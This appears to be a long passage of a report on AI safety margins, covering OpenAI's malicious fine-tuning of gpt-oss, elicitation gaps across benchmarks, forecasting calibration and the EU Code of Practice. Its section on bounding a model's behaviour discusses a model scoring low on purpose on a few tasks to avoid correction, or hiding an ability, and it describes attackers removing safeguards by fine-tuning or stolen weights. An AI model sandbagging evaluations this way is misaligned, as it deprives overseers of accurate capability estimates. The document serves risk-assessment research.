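| Unwritten laboratory know-how (multiple choice) | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower |

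The cybersecurity training barely helped. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on the professional challenges, and neither model could complete any of five small simulated networks unaided. The team then tried other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four points. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, and extra security practice did not fix them.

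Wallace and colleagues also estimated how well an attacker could do with repeated attempts. They used the pass@k formula but replaced *k* with *k*^α, because repeated attempts tend to fail in similar ways. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. By extending the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They think needing so many attempts would deter someone who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws might manage them. For that group, the low score reflects the expense of repeated attempts more than a limit on what the model can do.

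### The release decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company released the weights on 5 August 2025.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored close to gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, which narrowed the difference further. The comparison was fairly cautious, since malicious training would probably have raised the other models' scores too. But Wallace and colleagues point out that if developers rely on such comparisons, open models can pass a danger threshold through a series of small steps. If each new open model adds only 2 points to the best score so far, ten releases add 20.

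The claim that the model was below High therefore matters more, and it depends heavily on o3, which was itself close to the threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning method before the release, notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published procedures, so a great deal depended on its result.

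METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot calculate the safety margin. They know that gpt-oss scored a little below o3, and that o3 was below the threshold by an unpublished amount. METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR and two other reviewers.

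### Whether the result covers other attackers

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer (2025) calls this kind of test human-bounding elicitation. A red team of testers plays the people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds if the team has at least as much skill and labour as those people. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

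By that standard, OpenAI's result is a credible upper bound for amateurs and probably for most criminals, because few of them could match the company's reinforcement learning software or the staff who run it. The modest gains from the extra methods also suggest that no easy improvement was left.

The upper bound is weaker for anyone with more time. METR and the other reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their fine-tuning may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training dataset was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used basic tools, although other researchers had done better with agents that delegate work to one another. They also did no further pretraining, which might have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence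 that this omission matters little, because o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology data, did no better on biology tests.

The number of people who can try is a bigger problem. Suppose OpenAI's team could get more out of the model than 99% of outside teams. If 100 teams tried independently, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one did better. That team could then publish its improved weights, and the least skilled attacker would have them too. METR notes that OpenAI's study did not cover this possibility. OpenAI did not set out to simulate a case in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own work and releases the result.

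Methods also improve after the test. Clymer doubts that any red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and suggests forecasting improvements or repeating the test as they arrive. Repeating the test works well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add restrictions after a bad result. OpenAI could repeat its test on gpt-oss but could not withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Attackers will probably move on to newer open models, so what any one old model can be made to do matters less each year.

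*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that a developer that can't set an upper bound on what others will get out of a model has good reason to restrict access to it. In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to probe "upper-bound capabilities" but says the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds.

### Bounding the model's own behaviour

A model may also perform worse in a test than in deployment because real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Clymer calls the method for guarding against this generalization-bounding elicitation. The developer replaces the model in the test with a version that should behave at least as dangerously as the original ever would in deployment.

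One way to find a model's worst case is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This works if the developer has thought of every reason the model might do less than it can, the helpful-only training removes most of those reasons, and the rest are unlikely. For example, the training should remove a general reluctance to help with harmful tasks, because that reluctance would show up throughout the training.

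The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did. This works only if whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back in training, the training penalises the poor performance, and the penalty changes the model's behaviour. Training on human examples can fail because a model's best strategy may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so an agent that learned to copy people might do worse.

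A model might also score low on purpose, and training is less likely to correct this if the model does it on only a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for the final test. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. However, underperforming on only a few tasks may leave a suspicious dip in otherwise regular scores. Clymer thought that the models of the time could not yet reliably underperform in this way, but a developer would need new evidence for each new model.

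### Testing with and without safeguards

Refusals are a more ordinary reason for a low score. The released gpt-oss scores zero on the long biology questions because it refuses to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scores higher than the experts. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that companies should test every model with and without its safeguards.

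Testing a model without its safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past them with a clever prompt, fine-tuning or stolen weights. Testing it with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, because people keep finding new ways past them, but the result is still useful to a company that keeps the model on its own servers. If the model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer it to users there, though it should not release the weights. If the model has no dangerous abilities but refuses unreliably, a release may be safe, but the company will need better safeguards for the next model.

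*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, illustrates this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
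| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 would be a greater worry than Gemini 1.5 Pro if someone stole the weights of both, although the two look about equally safe when judged by refusals alone.

Companies don't always test a version of the model with all safeguards removed. Bowen and colleagues report that models Meta described as running "without guardrails" in one cybersecurity study still refused some requests. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, while letting customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice.

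### Measured elicitation gaps

Testers sometimes decline to give an upper bound. After testing o1-preview and o1-mini, METR reported that neither did better than the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what they could do. Later improvements on official scores support that caution.

The best-known case is Naptime, a Google project that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow flaws from 5% to 100%. The test comes from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a benchmark on which Meta's researchers tried several companies' models. Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024) quotes their conclusion that models were not likely to disrupt cyberattack and defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built Naptime at Google's Project Zero security team, also raised the top score on a harder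 set of memory corruption tests from 24% to 76%, but they still thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter much in practice. Meta's conclusion was probably right for 2024, but the low scores were poor evidence for it.

The gap on RE-Bench is harder to interpret. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's. Stein-Perlman reports that on four of the tasks Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a common name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while METR had previously got 0.51. In its report on the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gives a score of 0.24 on the same tasks. Anthropic also warns there that it had modified the tests and that its scores are "not directly comparable" to METR's, because the two organisations use different infrastructure. Some of the gap may therefore come from the tests rather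 than from weak elicitation. Stein-Perlman suspects weak elicitation but accepts that there may be a good reason for it. Whatever the cause, the gap between the two organisations' scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

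Large gaps have continued in 2026, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of larger token budgets on cyber tasks.

### An allowance based on past gaps

A developer could try to add a margin for weak elicitation large enough to have covered most past gaps. These are the five gaps from above that fit on a scale of 0 to 100, with the research scores multiplied by 100.

| Test | First score | Later score | Gap | What changed |
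|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 5 | 100 | 95 | Tools, agent design, several attempts |
| AI research (DeepMind) | 15 | 72 | 57 | Several attempts |
| Memory corruption | 24 | 76 | 52 | Tools and agent design |
| RE-Bench, four tasks | 21 | 51 | 30 | Different testers and infrastructure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 | Adapted setup |

The 95th percentile of these gaps is about 87 points by the usual interpolation. An allowance that large would be useless with a danger threshold of 60%, because even a model that scored zero would fail. Five cases are also too few, since a 95% bound by the conformal method requires at least 19.

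A different set of results suggests much smaller gains. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute raised token budgets on five benchmarks, the 95th percentile of the average gains was only about 12 points. The institute reported all five results, including those with almost no gain. By contrast, most of the gaps in the table became known because they were large, and Stein-Perlman calls the examples in that post cherry-picked. Few people write up a failed attempt to improve someone else's score, though Wallace and colleagues did so for their cybersecurity methods.

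This bias makes past gaps look larger than they typically are, but other biases make them look smaller. Each gap is measured only up to the best published score, and the true maximum may be higher. Outsiders cannot repeat many of the most sensitive tests because they lack access to them. Criminals and intelligence agencies do not publish their improvements, and a model that successfully hid an ability would leave no gap to record. The institute's figures are also averages over several models and reflect only one kind of help.

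Academic papers add little to the record of gaps between a model's first test results and later ones. *Frontier Lag* points out that a capability claim which omits the elicitation method is a claim about only one test configuration, and nobody can calculate a gap without knowing how the first testers worked. The available gaps are good evidence that a developer needs some safety margin, but they cannot determine its size.

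### Whether the gaps will shrink

Gaps measured in older models may overstate the problem for new ones, which need less help. In 2024, models often failed because they could not run programs or check their answers, which outsiders could fix with better software. Before release, developers now train models to use tools and reason at length. Wallace and colleagues say this is why their cybersecurity training achieved so little. Letting several copies of gpt-oss vote on an answer did not raise its biology scores either.

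This argument is fairly convincing for prompts and simple tools but less so for compute, because newer models have proved better than older ones at making progress with a large token budget. The 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with a general decline, since it involved one of the strongest models of November 2026. A developer would learn more by measuring the gap on its own model, with increasing amounts of effort, than by using an average from older models. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a good example of how to do this, although it covers only the methods the team had thought of by August 2025.

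## Forecasting tournaments and the upper tail of AI progress

A developer needs a forecast to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, and can get one by asking people with a good forecasting record. Since 2021, tournaments and surveys have collected thousands of forecasts about AI, often with a range as well as a best guess. Enough of the questions now have answers to check whether the top of the range was usually high enough to include the outcome.

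### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster might give a 90% interval of 40 to 70% for next year's best score on a test. That normally means a 5% chance of a score below 40% and a 5% chance of one above 70%. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the result. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the result, and events they call 20% likely happen about one time in five.

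Only the top of a forecast interval matters for a safety margin. If 90 of 100 90% intervals contain the outcome, as they should, but the outcome is above the top in all ten misses, then the upper bound held only 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%. An interval from 0 to 100% always contains the outcome, so even perfect coverage doesn't show that a forecast is useful.

### The 2021 Hypermind forecasts

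In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They asked entrants to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025.

In the first results, two of the four benchmark scores were much higher than the forecasters expected. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% at the time of the forecasts. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. A video recognition score was somewhat higher than expected and a score for resisting deliberately misleading images was somewhat lower, but both were within their intervals,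 so the 90% intervals covered 50% of the results.

If the intervals were correct and the results independent, the chance of two or more of the four results landing above the top of their intervals would be 1.4%. But the same progress in language models raised both MATH and MMLU scores, so the evidence against the intervals is weaker than it would be if the results were independent.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile. Samotsvety, a separate group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had no such limit. The 50.3% MATH score, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

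The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked much better, but a safety margin based on that forecast would still have failed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172 in the tournament. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to each of four AI results that occurred.

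| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are poor central estimates, but they look better as upper bounds. If each figure is the chance forecasters gave to a result at least that good, planning for the experts' 95th percentile would have covered the actual result on all four questions, and planning for the superforecasters' would have covered three. At the 90th percentile, the experts' forecasts would have covered three and the superforecasters' only one.

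The errors were also correlated. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. A much better explanation is that one cause, faster progress in language models, drove all four. A developer that relies on a separate forecast for each dangerous capability should therefore expect the forecasts to fail at the same time.

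The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, depending on the group. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. Machines captured 0.01 million.

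Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence for using trend lines to forecast AI progress, where the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss broke in 2026. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

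The tournament also did not show whose forecasts of extreme outcomes to trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the year-end values of several measures. The group was unusual in that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column shows how many of their 80% intervals contained the result.

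| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
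| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the actual result, almost exactly the 80% expected. For the other two measures, about 145 of 222 (65%) did. The benchmark figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication and may not have recalculated the coverage.

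This is the best evidence that people can set sensible ranges for AI progress a year ahead. But the 684 intervals amount to far fewer than 684 independent tests, because they cover only five results from a single year. If one more result had been as surprising as MATH, it would have fallen outside most of the intervals for its question.

The average also hides the errors that matter most for safety. On Cybench, 30% of the 80% intervals missed the actual score. The median forecast was 20 points too low, so in most of these misses the score was probably above the interval. Scores should exceed the top of an 80% interval one time in ten, but here they may have done so nearly three times in ten. Epoch AI suspects, based on the written explanations, that some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

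In the same survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Events with a 30% chance happen often, so this alone is weak evidence of a poor forecast. But many forecasters had wrongly argued that models would not give non-experts much help. Epoch AI notes a similar result in a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help.

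Some individuals erred in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, apparently overlooking that this is roughly the highest score the test allows.

### Metaculus

The case for a general bias towards underestimating AI is weaker on Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions, some with time horizons of only six months. For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell. If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly, so about a tenth of results fall above the 90th percentile.

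Across all the questions, the percentiles were consistent with an even spread. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, the closest of these measures to capability, and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers, so the errors partly cancelled out. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. One, for example, tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

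Prieto's analysis also indicates that the forecasts' tails were too thin. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. This suggests that the forecasters were overconfident, though it concerns the lower tail and doesn't directly show whether the upper tail was also too thin.

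### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes by 2030 or 2040, but models have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

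In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the improvement was smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. This is a fair caution against reading too much into one score, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for 2030.

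The same thing nearly happened again in 2026, when a published result came close to experts' median year-end forecast before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

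The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If this measure kept doubling every four months, the pace METR reported for time horizons in November, it would pass eight hours in October 2026.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were bolder but may also have been too low. In Planned Obsolescence, her median for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year was 169, up from 154. She estimated that this score corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, while LEAP's median expert had expected 75% by 2030. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 179.4 on Anthropic's similar internal version of the index.

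### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems since 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040.

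On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents worked for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified with several programs the next day.

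Even so, the question could resolve as "no" for 2027, because LEAP's terms require credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. A panel of five mathematicians must also judge that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that much depends on the prize rules, which require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. He concluded that a "yes" for 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025, and put the chance at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On this reading, both proofs came too late for 2027. They could count for 2030, but the prize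 institute took seven years to recognise the only problem solved before, and a similar delay would miss that deadline too.

LEAP's terms can be read more loosely, because they mention a report of a solution but not the award of the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but also says that a rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come, and defends an unhurried evaluation. The organisers will have to decide whether this counts as a report of a solution.

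The forecasts therefore combined how good AI would become at mathematics with how quickly an institute would recognise the result. Mayland suspected that the question's detailed terms had lowered other people's forecasts. Accounting for those terms was reasonable for anyone trying to win a forecasting contest, but a developer who took 20% as the chance that AI would be this good at mathematics by 2030 would have been badly misled.

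Stricter terms had a similar effect on Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. In June 2026, three months before the Navier-Stokes result, the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035.

A prize committee does not explain all the low forecasts. Cotra listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. Someone could dispute that the Navier-Stokes proof was done from scratch, because it built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed, but human mathematicians also build on each other's work.

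### Why the benchmark forecasts were low

Narrow intervals are the most obvious explanation. They fit the Hypermind results, where the software helped make the intervals narrow, but not the 2025 benchmarks, where coverage was about right. The forecasters may have learned from the earlier misses, or 2025 may have been a more predictable year, but it is hard to tell from five results.

Part of the problem is how people combine forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the Millennium question, for example, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%. A typical expert's interval leaves out this disagreement. If each source contributes half the variance, including both widens the interval by a factor of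 √2, or about 1.4. This correction is sensible, but it would have been much too small for the MATH forecast.

Forecasters may also anchor too closely on the latest figures they have seen. The revenue question gave an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts the true value at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error. On FrontierMath, anchoring led to errors in both directions. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, and about 10% too high afterwards.

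Benchmark scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the slow start will underestimate scores in the steep part. One way to test this explanation is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A standard S-curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so if the curve's shape fully explained the forecasting errors, they should mostly disappear.

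The last two columns of this table show the actual rise divided by the rise the median forecaster expected. A value of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher value means it was too low.

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 6.7% | 14% | 33% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
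| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The curve's shape seems to explain a good part of the two largest errors, both on benchmarks where scores started very low. But progress was also faster than people expected. After adjusting for the curve's shape, the MATH forecast was still too low by a factor of almost four, and the Cybench error didn't shrink at all.

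The last explanation is that surprising questions get more attention, which is true of the LEAP results so far. If a question asks for the highest score by 2030, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. The forecasts already overtaken are therefore a biased sample, and the panel's overestimates will only show up later. Researchers also tend to write questions about tests that models still fail, since scores on those tests have the most room to rise.

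The AI Digest survey avoids most of this, because its organisers chose the five benchmarks in advance and all resolved on the same date. Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. That still suggests some underestimation, but much less than the famous misses do.

### Widening the ranges by a fixed factor

If forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too low, a developer might multiply every forecast rise by a fixed number. Doubling the forecast rise would have been enough for all four 2025 benchmarks in the table, but not for MATH or LiveCodeBench Pro. It would also have been too little for AI revenue, which rose 2.3 times as much as the median forecaster expected.

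Covering the MATH result takes a factor of 7.5, which would have put the upper value for Cybench at about 237%. Using log-odds keeps upper values below 100%, and on that scale covering MATH takes a factor of only 3.9. Applying that factor to the other five forecasts gives upper values of 64% for LiveCodeBench Pro, 85% for FrontierMath, 98% for Cybench, and 99% for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. All five actual scores fell below these values, but the values exclude so little that a developer with a danger threshold of 60% on any of these tests would have had to assume that the next year's models would cross it.

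Even this factor offers only modest protection. It comes from the largest of six errors, and if the next error resembles those six, it has a 1 in 7 chance of being larger, by the reasoning behind conformal intervals. MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro are in the table partly because they were surprising, so the true chance may be lower for an ordinary benchmark. It could just as well be higher for a benchmark that measures a new kind of ability.

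A developer can raise the odds of a yes-or-no forecast, just as it can widen the range of a numerical one. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Multiplying the odds by four raises this to 8.6%, the same as the experts' figure. A developer that prepared for anything with at least a 5% chance would then have been ready, but one with a 10% cut-off would not.

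## Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice and in developers' decisions

European rules also let developers choose their own cut-offs. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from these developers.

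The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models, a date that has now passed, and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones.

### What the Code asks for

A signatory first defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin that allows for three sources of error:

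- the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, because the testers elicited the model badly or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before
- the safeguards may fail, because someone gets round them or turns them off

In the roof comparison, the first two raise the load and the third lowers the strength.

The clause about earlier assessments calls for a record of how often a developer's own findings held up, which few developers publish. If a company found ten models to be below a threshold and later withdrew two of those findings, it would be hard to justify 95% confidence in the same finding for an eleventh.

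An appendix requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the people who might misuse it could, and to give it tools like those it will have in real use. Samwald and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model and adjusting the computation and software available to it. They consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The early end of the range matters most because forecasters have often underestimated AI benchmark scores.

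Before a model goes on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report detailing the safety margin. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would no longer hold, which comes close to requiring a declared envelope.

### What the Code leaves open

The chapter gives no size for the margin, no method for calculating it and no confidence level. It requires the margin to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Risk estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate" and "critical", so a developer could express its margin as the difference between two such words.

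In the opening section's invented example, the allowance for weak elicitation decided whether the model passed. The Code requires a developer to consider elicitation but sets no minimum figure that the AI Office could use to reject an allowance that is too small.

The Code of Practice describes the outside thieves that a developer's security should consider as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It does not give a comparably specific description of the safety margin.

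The Code's decision not to set a single margin is defensible, because nobody has the data to justify one and a margin that suits cyberattacks may be wrong for biology. A fixed figure could also go out of date within months. But the Code could have required each developer to choose and state its own confidence level and allowance for elicitation. Outsiders could then compare developers, and the AI Office could check the figures against later results.

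Outsiders may never see the margin, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code is also weak on models that stay inside a company. It requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, while lighter tests continue throughout the model's life. Some of the most capable models never go on the market, and a developer may use them to build the next ones.

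### Acting without a bound

In May 2025, before the Code appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which included classifiers to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but said it could not clearly rule that out, although it had done so for every earlier model.

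OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse and run programs, as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of that level. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex.

In both decisions, the company had no upper bound on the model's capability, so it assumed the worse case. This is sensible when the safeguards are not too burdensome, and it means the company doesn't have to settle exactly how capable the model is. However, it doesn't show how far above the threshold the model might be.

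Google DeepMind sets its margin in advance by placing an alert threshold below each critical capability level, its term for the point at which a capability becomes dangerous. An alert should then come before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

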